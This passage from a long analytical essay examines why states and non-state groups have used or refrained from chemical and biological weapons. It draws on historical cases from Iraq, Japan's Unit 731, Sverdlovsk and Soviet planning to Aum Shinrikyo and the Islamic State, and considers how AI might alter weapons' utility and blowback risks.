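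Gas clearly helped Iraq at Faw, but Iraq also had many more troops, tanks and guns there than Iran did, so the battle doesn't show how much the gas added. It is also hard to tell from the war as a whole whether Iraq used gas because it was useful or because it had little to fear, since for most of the war Iran could not reply in kind and other governments imposed little punishment. The theory correctly predicts that Iraq was a likely user, but so does any theory based on fear of retaliation.

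Doubts about the usefulness of gas may also help explain why Iraq didn't use it in 1991, which people usually discuss in terms of American nuclear threats. Iraqi commanders faced a fast-moving army with masks, suits and sealed vehicles, and the ground war lasted only 100 hours. These conditions don't explain why the missiles Iraq fired at Israeli cities carried no gas, since cities are fixed targets, though Israel had given its citizens gas masks.

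The attacks on Iraq's Kurdish population had a different purpose. On 16 March 1988, shortly after Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters captured the town of Halabja, Iraqi aircraft bombed it with chemical weapons. Estimates of the death toll range from about 3,200 to 5,000, and nearly all of the dead were civilians. Iraq also gassed dozens of Kurdish villages in 1987 and 1988.

The people of Halabja were crowded together, unprotected and unable to leave quickly, so gas killed many of them, as the theory predicts. But ordinary bombs also kill unprotected civilians, and Iraq had plenty of bombs. The advantage of gas was probably the terror it caused. The government wanted to empty the Kurdish countryside, and many villagers who had stayed through years of shelling fled from gas. Soldiers rounded up many of those who fled, and most of the tens of thousands of Kurds who died in the 1988 campaign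 were shot. Later that year, further gas attacks drove tens of thousands of people into Turkey.

Part of this terror came from the weapon's reputation. The stigma that makes gas politically damaging to use can therefore make it more useful to a government that wants to frighten people.

### The American decision of 1969

On 30 October 1969 American officials met at the White House to discuss whether to keep their biological weapons. National Security Council staff wrote in a summary for the meeting that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility". Their effects were hard to predict or confine, retaliating with them would take too long, and they would probably add nothing once both sides were firing nuclear weapons. Agents meant only to make people ill might help if the United States struck first, but only against a poorly prepared enemy who couldn't escalate.

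The National Security Council's minutes, *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), show that the military could say little in reply. Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy spoke for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who wanted to keep the full range of weapons. When Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, asked for an example of first use, Vannoy suggested an attack on an island, where people would develop a fever within two to four days and stay ill for a week or more. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, answered that there was little data on how well the weapons would work even there.

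Vannoy also argued that biological weapons would be highly effective against civilians. Kissinger asked why the United States would need them if it was using nuclear weapons anyway, and Vannoy replied that it depended on how much destruction was wanted. No other agency supported the Joint Chiefs.

Money mattered relatively little. The production plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, cost about $5 million a year, and replacing one decaying stock of a crop disease cost another $800,000. But the United States had no militarily significant quantity of lethal biological agents, so having a real capability would have meant expanding the programme. The staff considered the political damage from expansion unacceptable and saw no military advantage to offset it.

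Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, had been making a different argument since 1963, that cheap biological weapons would help countries that couldn't afford nuclear ones. In the Statecraft interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he recalls asking at Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre, why it made anthrax. A colonel said it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons, but Meselson thought a "super cheap strategic weapon" was exactly the problem. In the mid-1960s, the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency also worried that these weapons would spread, particularly to developing countries.

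It isn't clear how much this argument influenced Nixon. Everyone at the October meeting agreed that a country could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, but the staff's summary doesn't mention proliferation. The main evidence that the argument mattered is Meselson's own account, given more than fifty years later.

The two arguments, that the weapons were nearly useless and that they were dangerously effective, are compatible because a weapon's utility depends on the alternatives. Biological weapons added little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, but they might have added a great deal for one with none. The American decision is therefore weak evidence about what a country without nuclear weapons would do. It also doesn't show that the technology had failed. According to *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the programme had "finally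 reached fruition" after 25 years when Nixon ended it.

The different treatment of chemical weapons suggests that utility mattered. All the agencies supported a promise not to use lethal chemical weapons first, but several wanted to keep some for retaliation. If Soviet troops attacked with gas, American retaliation with gas would slow them down by forcing them to wear masks and heavy protective clothing too. Nixon kept the chemical stockpile and gave up the biological one. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare", so that the two programmes would be considered separately.

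Nixon's decision a few months later to give up toxins had less to do with utility. Meselson had written a paper on the subject for Kissinger, who later said that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon. That section quoted a question from a newspaper editorial about how a president could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism. The prospect of embarrassment may be enough to make a government give up a weapon it expects little from.

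### Assimilation: building an army around a weapon

Even a potentially effective weapon is of little use to an army that hasn't prepared for it. Julian Perry Robinson, a British specialist in chemical and biological weapons, called this preparation "assimilation". The army has to write the weapon into its doctrine, train troops to use it and to fight on contaminated ground, and set up a system to store and supply it. Until then, commanders plan without it and have little reason to ask for it.

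Germany had not yet assimilated gas into its military operations when it attacked with chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. The gas opened a gap several kilometres wide in the Allied line, but the German commanders had not expected so much success and had too few reserves nearby to exploit it. By 1918 the Germans routinely used gas shells in their bombardments. Iraq made a similar change between its improvised attacks of 1983 and its planned offensives of 1988.

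In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of chemical agents but had not integrated them into its forces. According to the National Security Council minutes, American forces at European air bases had no protective clothing or decontamination equipment. Vannoy thought adequate retaliation would take eight tons of agent per division per day. A summary by the council's staff estimated that the stocks in Germany would last about five days in large-scale use, and that bringing more from the United States without warning would take about two weeks. The army could therefore have been without chemical agents for more than a week. The staff considered the stocks too small to be effective, though large enough to attract criticism.

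Biological weapons were even less a part of ordinary military planning. *The Germy Paradox* (2019), a series of essays on Eukaryote Writes Blog, asks why nobody seems to use biological weapons if they are as cheap and deadly as people fear. It notes that earlier studies tended to count either the very few weapons that states used or every organism that their laboratories tried, and instead looks at what governments planned to do with the weapons.

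Governments mostly had no definite plans for using the weapons. The British, Canadian, French and South African programmes never mass-produced a finished weapon. The Soviet Union developed more agents into weapons than anyone else, but the essays find no concrete war plans that included them. Where plans existed, they were usually vague and meant for retaliation. The nearest thing to a close call after the Second World War came during the Cuban missile crisis, when American aircraft were loaded, without authorisation, with an incapacitating virus. The essays cite the historian Jeanne Guillemin for this episode.

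The Soviet case is the least certain because so many of the military records remain secret, and plans that appear not to exist may be in them. The *Germy Paradox* essays treat low utility as only part of the explanation. They also consider the taboo against the weapons and the difficulty of making them, which takes good management as well as technical skill. They add that Britain, the United States and Iraq, whose stated strategy was retaliation, all had nuclear weapons or were trying to get them, so these governments were not simply treating biological weapons as a cheap substitute for a nuclear bomb.

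Assimilation, meaning an army's preparation to use a weapon, explains large, sustained campaigns better than small or first attacks. Germany used chlorine before its army was ready to take advantage of it, and Rhodesia's poisonings needed only a small secret group. Assimilation is also partly a result of intentions, since a government that has decided to use a weapon will start preparing its army to do so.

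### Whether the norm made the weapons less useful

Price and Tannenwald's point about stigma and investment suggests that the weapons' low utility may be partly a result of the norm against them, rather than a rival explanation for their limited use.

The First World War is the best evidence against this. Governments on both sides put leading chemists to work on gas, fired it in enormous quantities and had few scruples left, but masks still kept most soldiers alive. Moral disapproval also doesn't explain the problems that wind and movement cause for the user. During the Cold War, both superpowers spent decades and large sums on these weapons, and Devereaux argues that they looked for a good use for gas against each other and never found one.

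The objection is more convincing for wars in which gas would probably have worked. In Korea the front hardly moved from mid-1951, Chinese troops often attacked in large numbers with little protection, and the United States had gas. Similar conditions led Iraq to use it. Devereaux would answer that American artillery and aircraft could stop massed attacks without gas. That is true, but they didn't end two years of stalemate. The same objection applies to the Japanese-held caves in the Pacific.

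Low utility therefore explains most of the restraint in mobile wars between well-equipped armies, but the norm or some other deterrent has to explain much of the restraint in static ones. Low utility and the norm also reinforce each other. If a weapon offers only a small advantage, even a mild political penalty is enough to rule it out, and an army that expects never to use a weapon won't train with it, which makes the weapon less useful.

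The reason for the low utility matters for forecasts. A breakthrough could quickly remove a technical limitation, such as the effectiveness of masks. Making up for decades of neglect would take longer, because an army would have to buy equipment, write doctrine and run exercises. Other governments would have a good chance of noticing these preparations.

### How AI could change the comparison

AI would make these weapons more useful in battle only if it addressed the reasons armies rejected them, such as wind, masks and mobile enemies. Nerve agents are already extremely lethal, so insufficient toxicity was not a main reason. In 2022, drug-discovery software produced a list of new molecules that might be more toxic than VX, but such a list does little to solve the other problems.

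An agent that could defeat protective equipment would matter much more. Devereaux expects that such an agent would quickly bring back chemical warfare, but took comfort in 2020 that leading militaries were not investing heavily in finding one. That is less comforting if AI makes the search cheap, because a government could then search without a large and visible programme.

AI is further from designing new biological weapons than new chemical ones. In September 2025 Samuel King and colleagues reported that AI models trained on genetic sequences had designed viable new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, a post on Eukaryote Writes Blog, whose author also wrote the *Germy Paradox* essays, answers "Not really" and adds "Not yet, anyway". Even a clearly new virus would not answer all the objections of 1969. More predictable effects would answer one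 of them, but an infection would still take time to develop, and a nuclear power would still have little need for the weapon.

AI could also make the weapons less useful by improving detection and medicine. This should matter more against biological weapons than chemical ones, because the incubation period, which makes biological weapons less useful in battle, also gives doctors time to respond. Nerve agents can kill within minutes, so developing treatments faster helps only if they are ready before the attack. Rich countries would probably get the new defences first, as they did with masks, leaving poorly equipped armies and civilians as the easiest targets.

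Cheap drones give armies a better alternative to gas. By most estimates they now cause the majority of casualties in Ukraine, and they give poor armies a precise weapon that they could not previously afford. Drones should therefore make gas less appealing, especially to poor armies, which have been the most likely to use it. But armies can also use drones to deliver gas, as Russian troops have done with tear gas.

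Drones are an alternative to gas only for aims that both can serve. A government that wanted to kill a large part of an enemy's population and had no nuclear weapons would gain little from better drones. This situation worried Meselson in 1963. Generals have long found biological weapons useless on the battlefield, but that is little reassurance about a government with this aim.

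## Fear of losing control of the weapon

Even a government that wants to kill much of an enemy's population may hold back if the disease could spread to its own people. This risk, called blowback, is one of three ways to lose control of a weapon. An agent can also escape from a laboratory or factory, or an officer can use it without orders. A government runs these last two risks by having the weapon, even if it never decides to use it.

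How much blowback should worry a potential user depends on three things:

**expected blowback = q × D × v**

Here q is the chance that the agent reaches people the user cares about, D is the number of them who would then die, and v is how much each of those deaths matters to the user. If a government sees a 5 per cent chance that a disease it releases will come back and kill a million of its citizens, its expected loss is 50,000 people. A vaccine that prevents 95 per cent of those deaths cuts the expected loss to 2,500, and choosing a target on another continent may cut it further by lowering q. If v is zero, the user has no reason to fear blowback.

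### Japan's losses to its own weapon

The best-known case of blowback comes from Japan's biological campaign in China. Ishii Shiro, an army doctor, built a network of secret units that had about 10,000 staff by the end of 1939, according to *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program* (Tsuneishi, 2005). The most notorious, Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, killed about 3,000 people in experiments.

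The network's attacks on Chinese cities worked less well than Ishii had hoped. In October 1940 Japanese aircraft dropped plague-infected fleas on Ningbo. Ishii had expected the disease to spread quickly through a crowded city, but the epidemic ended in early December after killing 106 people. In February 1941 he told a superior that starting an epidemic on purpose was "not as easy as some people think". Chinese officials also learned to respond, and a similar attack on Changde that autumn caused fewer than ten casualties.

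Estimates for the whole campaign are far higher and vary widely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Japan* puts Chinese deaths in the tens of thousands and perhaps as high as 200,000, while EBSCO's *Unit 731* gives a range from 30,000 to more than 500,000. Japan destroyed many of its records at the end of the war, so this range is unlikely to narrow much.

In 1942 Ishii's units spread cholera and other diseases during an offensive in Zhejiang and Jiangxi provinces, and Japanese troops then advanced into the same areas. According to the figures Tsuneishi uses, more than 10,000 of them fell ill and more than 1,700 died, mostly of cholera. If these figures are right, biological weapons killed 16 times as many Japanese soldiers in this campaign as they had killed residents of Ningbo.

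Those figures come from one Japanese medic, whom American forces captured at the end of 1944. The medic had seen the death toll in statistics at a unit headquarters in Nanjing and thought the true number was higher, because officers habitually reduced embarrassing figures. EBSCO says only that the accident infected more than a thousand soldiers with cholera. Cholera and dysentery were common in wartime China, so some of the soldiers may have caught them naturally. The exact toll is uncertain, but even the lowest figure would have alarmed a commander.

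After blowback killed Japanese soldiers, the army's general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons, but the programme continued. Ishii's group treated the blowback as a technical problem and turned to bombs and shells that would keep Japanese troops further from the disease. It had a new bomb ready by the end of 1944.

### The preference for agents that do not spread

Most other state programmes concentrated on agents that rarely or never pass from person to person. Iraq filled its biological warheads with anthrax and toxins. The Indian defence institute IDSA's *Yersinia pestis, Biological Warfare, and Bioterrorism* notes that Japan and the Soviet Union turned plague into a weapon but the United States decided not to. Even the early Soviet programme mostly followed this pattern. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists nine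 agents that the programme turned into weapons before the 1970s. Only smallpox and plague spread directly between people, though lice can carry a third, typhus, from one person to another.

Fear of blowback would explain this preference, but so would the ordinary military wish to control where a weapon takes effect. The American programme required a vaccine or treatment for every agent it studied, according to Alibek (1998), *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*, testimony to the US Congress by a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the civilian arm of the Soviet programme. The rule was meant to protect laboratory workers, though it would also have made blowback less deadly. Soviet scientists, by contrast, considered the best agents to be those for which there was no prevention or cure.

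### Sverdlovsk and other escapes

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, after workers failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The National Interest's *Forget Coronavirus for a Sec* reports that Alibek heard the true number was about 105. Early rumours in the West had put the death toll at a thousand or more.

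Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The military did not tell even local health officials what had happened, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* points out that these health officials might have saved more people if they had known. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) describes a 1980 American intelligence assessment based on four Soviet informants, who said the authorities had moved the patients to a military hospital and kept mourners away from the funerals.

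The cause was not established until the 1990s. American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson to examine its evidence, but he remained sceptical, and in 1988 he called the tainted-meat explanation "completely plausible". In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the outbreak, admitted that a military accident had caused it.

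Meselson took a team to the city that year and again in 1993. Preserved tissue from the victims' chests showed that they had breathed the spores in. The team also mapped where the victims had been. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the compound. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Contaminated meat would not produce that pattern.

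The size of the release is still disputed. Meselson's estimate was small enough to be consistent with defensive research, while American analysts thought far more had escaped. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) describes the source as an industrial production facility, as did former members of the Soviet programme. Some Russian officials still deny the accident.

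The death toll depended heavily on luck. Alibek told PBS Frontline that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That number is speculative, but a different wind could certainly have exposed many more people. Anthrax isn't contagious, so there was no wider epidemic.

Two earlier Soviet escapes did involve contagious diseases. In 1937 a scientist unknowingly caught plague while working on a vaccine and travelled to Moscow, where he infected two people. All three died. In the early 1970s smallpox from an open-air test in the Aral Sea infected a scientist on a research ship. Zilinskas reports that 11 other people then caught it and five died.

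None of these accidents ended the programme. The Kremlin moved the institute to an island after the plague deaths, and the military moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan after Sverdlovsk. When a scientist died of Marburg virus in 1988 after pricking himself with a needle, the Ministry of Defence approved the strain from his body for use in weapons, according to Smithson.

Escapes do not count as use, because nobody intended them, but they add to the danger of having a programme. Three known escapes infected outsiders in about 64 years, or roughly 5 per 100 programme-years. That is about ten times the rate at which states with biological programmes began a campaign against another country. The Soviet programme was much larger than any other, so a typical programme would probably have fewer escapes, though some escapes may have been kept secret.

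### Secret units and unauthorised use

Governments usually gave these weapons to small units outside the normal chain of command. Japan ran its first human experiments in a secret unit under the vice chief of staff of its army in Manchuria, and the unit's doctors used false names. The Soviet Union put its military programme under a separate directorate of the General Staff and classified the programme more strictly than its nuclear weapons.

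This arrangement makes unauthorised use less likely, since few officers have access to the weapon or know how to use it. A ruler who fears a coup has another reason to keep it from the regular army. But the main motive for secrecy seems to have been to hide wrongdoing. Tsuneishi says that Japan set up secret units because those involved knew that experiments on people were inhumane, and the Soviet programme violated a treaty that the Soviet Union had signed.

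Tight control also has a military disadvantage. If only the ruler can order an attack, an enemy can prevent one by killing the ruler or cutting communications. Saddam Hussein's standing orders to his missile crews would have avoided this problem, but only by leaving the decision to junior officers. The unauthorised loading of American aircraft during the Cuban missile crisis suggests that unauthorised use is a danger even in a well-organised military.

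Secrecy hurt readiness too. Japanese soldiers in Zhejiang marched into areas their own side had contaminated, and Tsuneishi thinks better communication between the troops was the only way to prevent it from happening again. In the Soviet Union, scientists could not discuss their work with colleagues in neighbouring laboratories, and very few members of the General Staff knew the programme existed.

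Zilinskas reports that between 1990 and 1993 American researchers interviewed former Soviet military planners at length about strategy, and the two volumes that resulted don't contain the word "biological". Zilinskas attributes this to extreme secrecy. The omission would also make sense if biological weapons had little place in the actual war plans, and an army can't plan properly around a weapon that most of its planners have never heard of.

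The Soviet Union partly made up for this by keeping its factories ready. Some plants did civilian work in peacetime but could switch quickly to making weapons, and Smithson reports that others produced agents continuously. So the weapons might have been available at short notice, but most of the officers fighting where they were used would have been unprepared.

### What Soviet planners assumed

The Soviet programme is the strongest evidence that fear of blowback doesn't always stop a government from developing contagious weapons. In 1969 the CIA judged that the Soviet military was sceptical about biological weapons, partly because their effects were unpredictable and the Soviet population was vulnerable to them. Smithson considers the CIA's judgement badly wrong. It was probably more accurate for 1969 than for later years, since Zilinskas reports that the programme was stagnating in the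 late 1960s and that the military command considered ending it.

Instead, the Soviet leadership approved a much larger programme in about 1971 and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. By the late 1980s more than 60,000 people worked on biological weapons. Alibek told Congress that the Soviet Union had stockpiled dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. American agencies thought he exaggerated how much it could produce, though visitors to the plants later found enormous capacity.

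Soviet doctrine dealt with the risk of blowback mainly by keeping biological weapons at a distance. It ruled out using them at the front. For targets well behind the front, it called mostly for agents that make people ill without killing them and do not spread easily. Smallpox and plague were "strategic" weapons, meaning they were for use against the United States and other distant countries.

Timing may have mattered as much as distance. Zilinskas infers from Soviet military assessments that contagious diseases could have been meant for use against North America after an all-out nuclear war. The assessments from around 1970 suggested that such a war would leave the Soviet Union far worse off than the United States, and an epidemic among American survivors might have narrowed the gap. By then it would hardly matter that infections act slowly. With few ships or aircraft still crossing the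 oceans, the disease would also be less likely to reach the Soviet Union, which would have less to lose if it did because nuclear weapons had already destroyed the country.

When Zilinskas and a co-author asked former Soviet weapons scientists how the military would have used the weapons, many named China as the target. No ocean separated China from the Soviet Union, and although nearly all Soviet citizens had been vaccinated against smallpox, many people in nearby countries such as Afghanistan and Pakistan had not. Zilinskas therefore thinks a non-contagious agent would have made more sense against China. On this account, fear of blowback affected which disease the planners would use against which country, but not whether they developed contagious weapons.

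This account of the war plans is partly guesswork, since neither Zilinskas nor the scientists had seen any. The list of strategic agents is better evidence, because Alibek helped update it in 1989.

The planners' assumptions also became less safe over time. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination around 1980, after the disease was eradicated, so a growing number of Soviet children had no protection. Strains that could defeat existing vaccines or drugs would have made this worse, unless the Soviet Union also had a new vaccine and time to give it to everyone. Yet in 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a plan that included more capacity to make smallpox.

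These dangers may have failed to stop the programme partly because its promoters never had to decide whether to use the weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to persuade the leadership, reportedly cared little about weapons but wanted money and influence for Soviet biology. He is supposed to have said that the party would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, left such matters to the Ministry of Defence. According to a senior general, Brezhnev trembled when a military exercise required him to decide about using nuclear weapons. Such a leader might well approve a smallpox weapon but refuse to launch it.

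The Soviet Union is not known to have used its contagious weapons. Alibek believes it very likely used tularemia, which doesn't spread between people, against German troops in 1942, but the outbreak may have been natural. If Alibek is right, the strict count of states that used biological weapons against another country would rise from two to three out of 23, or 13 per cent.

### Selective agents and protected users

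AI would weaken this restraint if it helped to design an agent that harmed only the enemy. A US Army journal discussed this idea in 1970, in an article called "Ethnic Weapons" about agents that might affect some populations and not others. Zilinskas thinks the article reached the head of the Soviet programme, and that Soviet officers would have taken it as a sign of official American interest. Bentley notes that scientists have tried to develop such weapons, but these attempts are not evidence that the weapons can work.

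There are good reasons to doubt that an agent could be made to harm only one nation. Most human genetic variation lies within populations rather than between them, so it is hard to find a difference that separates one nation from another. A contagious agent can also change as it spreads, and may not remain selective. An agent that infected 50 million people on the user's side and killed only 1 per cent of them would kill 500,000.

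It is unclear whether AI could overcome these problems. A government would also have to trust a prediction that a contagious agent would spare a particular population, because it could hardly test the agent on those people. Restraint depends on what leaders believe about blowback. Even if selective weapons are impossible, a leader who wrongly trusted a computer's prediction might launch an attack that killed people on both sides.

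Protecting one's own side first is more plausible, because it needs only a vaccine or drug that works. Armies can often protect their soldiers this way without arousing suspicion. In 1944 the Soviet Union vaccinated 9,000 soldiers against anthrax before they entered Romania, because the disease was a natural threat there. Protecting a whole country would be much harder to hide. AI might shorten the search for a vaccine, but the government would still have to manufacture millions of doses and explain why everyone needed them. Other countries might notice and start preparing their own. A small group that cared only about its own members would need very few doses.

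Fear of blowback deters only people who care about some population that the weapon might reach. It should be strongest for contagious agents, which could reach almost anyone, and for governments that depend on the people at risk. It does not deter someone who wants as many people as possible to die, and who may see uncontrolled spread as an advantage. Fear of catching the disease might still deter such a person, unless they are willing to die. Nearly all the evidence about this restraint comes from states, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI put a contagious weapon within reach of individuals.

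## Groups and individuals: who tried, who stopped and why

Groups and individuals have tried to get chemical and biological weapons much more often than governments have, but have killed far fewer people with them. The Violent Non-State Actor CBRN database, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists 581 attempts to obtain such weapons, of which 263 (45 per cent) succeeded. Individuals succeeded less often than groups, and attempts to obtain biological agents succeeded less often than other attempts. In an older survey of the twentieth century, Carus found 14 cases in which terrorists took an interest in biological agents, and in eight of these they acquired one. With so few cases, the underlying share could plausibly be from 29 to 82 per cent.

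Someone who acquires an agent still has to do much more to kill people with it. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history.

Such databases include only the attempts that somebody noticed. An attempt that fails quietly leaves no victims and often no court case, so failures are probably missing more often than successes. If the compilers found all 263 successes but only half of the failures, the true success rate would be 29 per cent. The databases also miss undetected poisonings and some foiled plots that intelligence agencies keep secret.

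The most important gap in the databases is that nobody can list the people who could have got such a weapon but never wanted one, or who briefly considered it and gave up. The databases therefore help to estimate how often attempts succeed, but help little in estimating how many capable people try.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and a leader who wanted to kill on a huge scale, and the usual restraints did not stop him. Asahara Shoko founded the group in Tokyo in 1984. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its peaceful beginnings in yoga, massage and alternative medicine. Asahara later taught that an apocalyptic war was approaching and that killing people could save their souls. In 1989 his followers murdered a lawyer who was working against the cult, and the lawyer's wife and baby son. In February 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament and lost badly,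 and the biological programme began soon afterwards.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars in donations, and recruits from Japan's best universities. Between 1990 and 1993, members tried repeatedly to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but no one seems to have fallen ill. When they released anthrax from the roof of one of the cult's buildings in 1993, neighbours complained about the smell. Scientists who later tested a sample found a harmless strain of the kind used in animal vaccines.

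Bleek notes in *CNS Issue Brief* that the cult kept trying despite repeated failure. Outsiders learned of its attempts only after 1995, so a count of biological attacks compiled in 1994 would have missed a group that had already tried several times to commit mass murder.

The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Tsuchiya Masami, a chemist and member, made sarin in 1993, and the cult started building a plant meant to produce tons of it. In June 1994 members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute against the cult. The judges survived, but seven other people died. For months the police suspected a local man whose wife was among the worst injured, and her death in 2008 brought the toll to eight.

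On 1 January 1995 a newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and Asahara had the stock destroyed. In March he learned that the police were planning a raid. Members hurriedly made a new batch, and on the morning of 20 March five of them released it on five trains of the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died, and a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, so published tolls differ. More than 5,000 people went to hospital, many of them frightened rather than poisoned. According to Transformer, a more competent release could have killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Police raided the cult two days after the attack, and in 2018 Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers.

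### Why the biological programme failed

Security officials often take Aum's failure as a sign that people exaggerate the danger of bioterrorism. They doubt that a terrorist group could make a biological weapon work if a rich cult with trained scientists couldn't. The researchers Marshall and Juelich disputed this in the online magazine War on the Rocks in November 2026. Ovchinsky's *ИИ и биотерроризм* ("AI and bioterrorism", 2026) summarises their argument in Russian.

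Aum may have had less expertise than people credit it with. Endo Seiichi, who ran the biological programme, had studied veterinary medicine and started graduate work in virology without finishing it. But the cult worked mainly with bacteria and their toxins, about which he had no specialist knowledge. A weapons programme also needs engineers and people from several other fields. Endo handed important tasks to members with no training in biology, and members without engineering skills improvised the equipment.

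The rest of their explanation draws on interviews with former members and on work by Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, and several colleagues. On this account, the cult's poor organisation made it hard to use what its members knew. Secrecy kept people with relevant knowledge away from the work. Senior figures who didn't understand the technical questions made the decisions, and rivalry between projects encouraged members to attack before testing anything properly. The cult once considered buying a ready-made sprayer but would have had to wait two months for it, so Asahara told his followers to build one. His doctor, Nakagawa Tomomasa, remembered it breaking down repeatedly.

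NTI similarly blames the cult's bungling as much as the difficulty of the task, and warns that later groups may be less inept. But poor organisation can't be the whole explanation, because the chemical programme had the same leader, the same secrecy and much the same rivalry, and still produced a nerve agent that killed people. Either biological weapons were harder to make or Tsuchiya was better qualified for his job than Endo was for his. With only one programme of each kind, it is difficult to tell which mattered more.

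Other groups would probably share some of the cult's weaknesses. Another group might recruit a better biologist, but any group planning mass murder has to hide the work from outsiders and most of its own members, and fear of arrest will make it hurry. People prepared to carry out such a plan also often follow a leader nobody dares to contradict. Marshall and Juelich are right that Aum's failure doesn't prove the next group will fail, but bad luck wasn't the only cause of that failure.

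### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Al-Qaeda wanted chemical and biological weapons for years but made little progress. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, recounts that Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and that American forces found laboratories and plans for nerve agents in Afghanistan after the September 11 attacks. The group hoped that hiring a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest way to get a biological weapon. It found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who complained that he lacked money, staff and time and was unwilling to do any laboratory work himself.

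Accounts differ on how much the group achieved. Harmouch says that Ahmed and Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain, obtained anthrax strains, while Ovchinsky reports that Ahmed struggled to get strains that cause disease. The American invasion ended the work, so no one knows what it would have produced.

Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda never carried out such an attack on the United States because intelligence agencies and armed forces kept breaking up its laboratories and killing its experts, not because it lacked intent or even ability. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, gives much the same explanation. Harmouch runs a security consultancy and Morell was describing the achievements of his own agency, so both have an interest in this explanation. It fits what happened in Afghanistan, but it fits less well with the later record of al-Qaeda's branches in Yemen and Iraq,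 which had some room to operate and still produced only crude weapons.

In at least one case, the group's own leaders seem to have stopped an attack. George Tenet, who headed the CIA at the time, wrote in his memoirs that bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in 2003 because he had something better in mind. If Tenet's account is right, al-Zawahiri thought the attack was too small, so his decision to cancel it is not very reassuring.

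Al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq showed no restraint. In 2006 and 2007 it set off a series of chlorine bombs. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told the terrorism researcher Peter Bergen that the explosions killed people but the chlorine did not. Bergen's article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, describes how the group grew into the Islamic State. At its height the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and could tax more people than live in New York City. It used chlorine dozens of times, and between 2015 and 2017 it put weak mustard gas into bombs and rockets.

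Robert Bunker concluded in a 2019 study for the U.S. Army War College that the Islamic State used chemical agents as soon as it could make them. Egypt, Iraq and Iran did the same when they acquired chemical weapons during wars. Air strikes on the Islamic State's experts and workshops held its programme back, and the group never assimilated the weapons as an army would, by combining them with its drones, vehicle bombs or ordinary attacks. A mustard attack in Mosul in April 2017 sent 25 Iraqi soldiers for medical treatment. The year before, a shell that landed on an air base housing hundreds of American troops injured nobody.

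The Islamic State's record is strong evidence that some groups are willing to use chemical weapons. The group was already fighting a war and murdering prisoners on camera, and it used every chemical weapon it managed to make. The poor quality of the weapons limited the deaths.

### Attackers who did not want mass death

The Rajneesh movement had a much smaller aim. Its commune in rural Oregon wanted to win the county elections of November 1984, and some of its leaders planned to make other voters too ill to vote. In September and October they contaminated food in ten restaurants in the town of The Dalles as a trial run. The attack made 751 people ill and put 45 of them in hospital, but nobody died.

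The group had also brought in thousands of homeless people, hoping they would vote for its candidates. After the state blocked this plan, the group gave up on the election and didn't repeat the attack on election day. Health officials at first blamed restaurant workers who hadn't washed their hands. The truth emerged a year later, when the movement's leaders fell out and its guru publicly accused his former secretary. The attackers had a reason to hide what they had done, since they wanted votes, and killing people would not have served that aim.

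The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from someone with far more skill, Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax at the US Army's biodefence laboratory and acted alone. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. The FBI suggested that he sent the letters because he feared for the future of the anthrax vaccine programme and wanted to show that the country needed it.

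The letters said they contained anthrax or advised readers to take penicillin, which suggests the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. They also carried slogans such as "Death to America", apparently to put the blame on Muslims. The sender, an expert with access to one of the deadliest known agents, killed five people, probably fewer than he could have.

Neither of these attackers seems to have wanted mass death, unlike Aum and some of al-Qaeda's leaders. Counts of biological attacks include both cases, so forecasters have even fewer cases directly relevant to catastrophe than the counts suggest.

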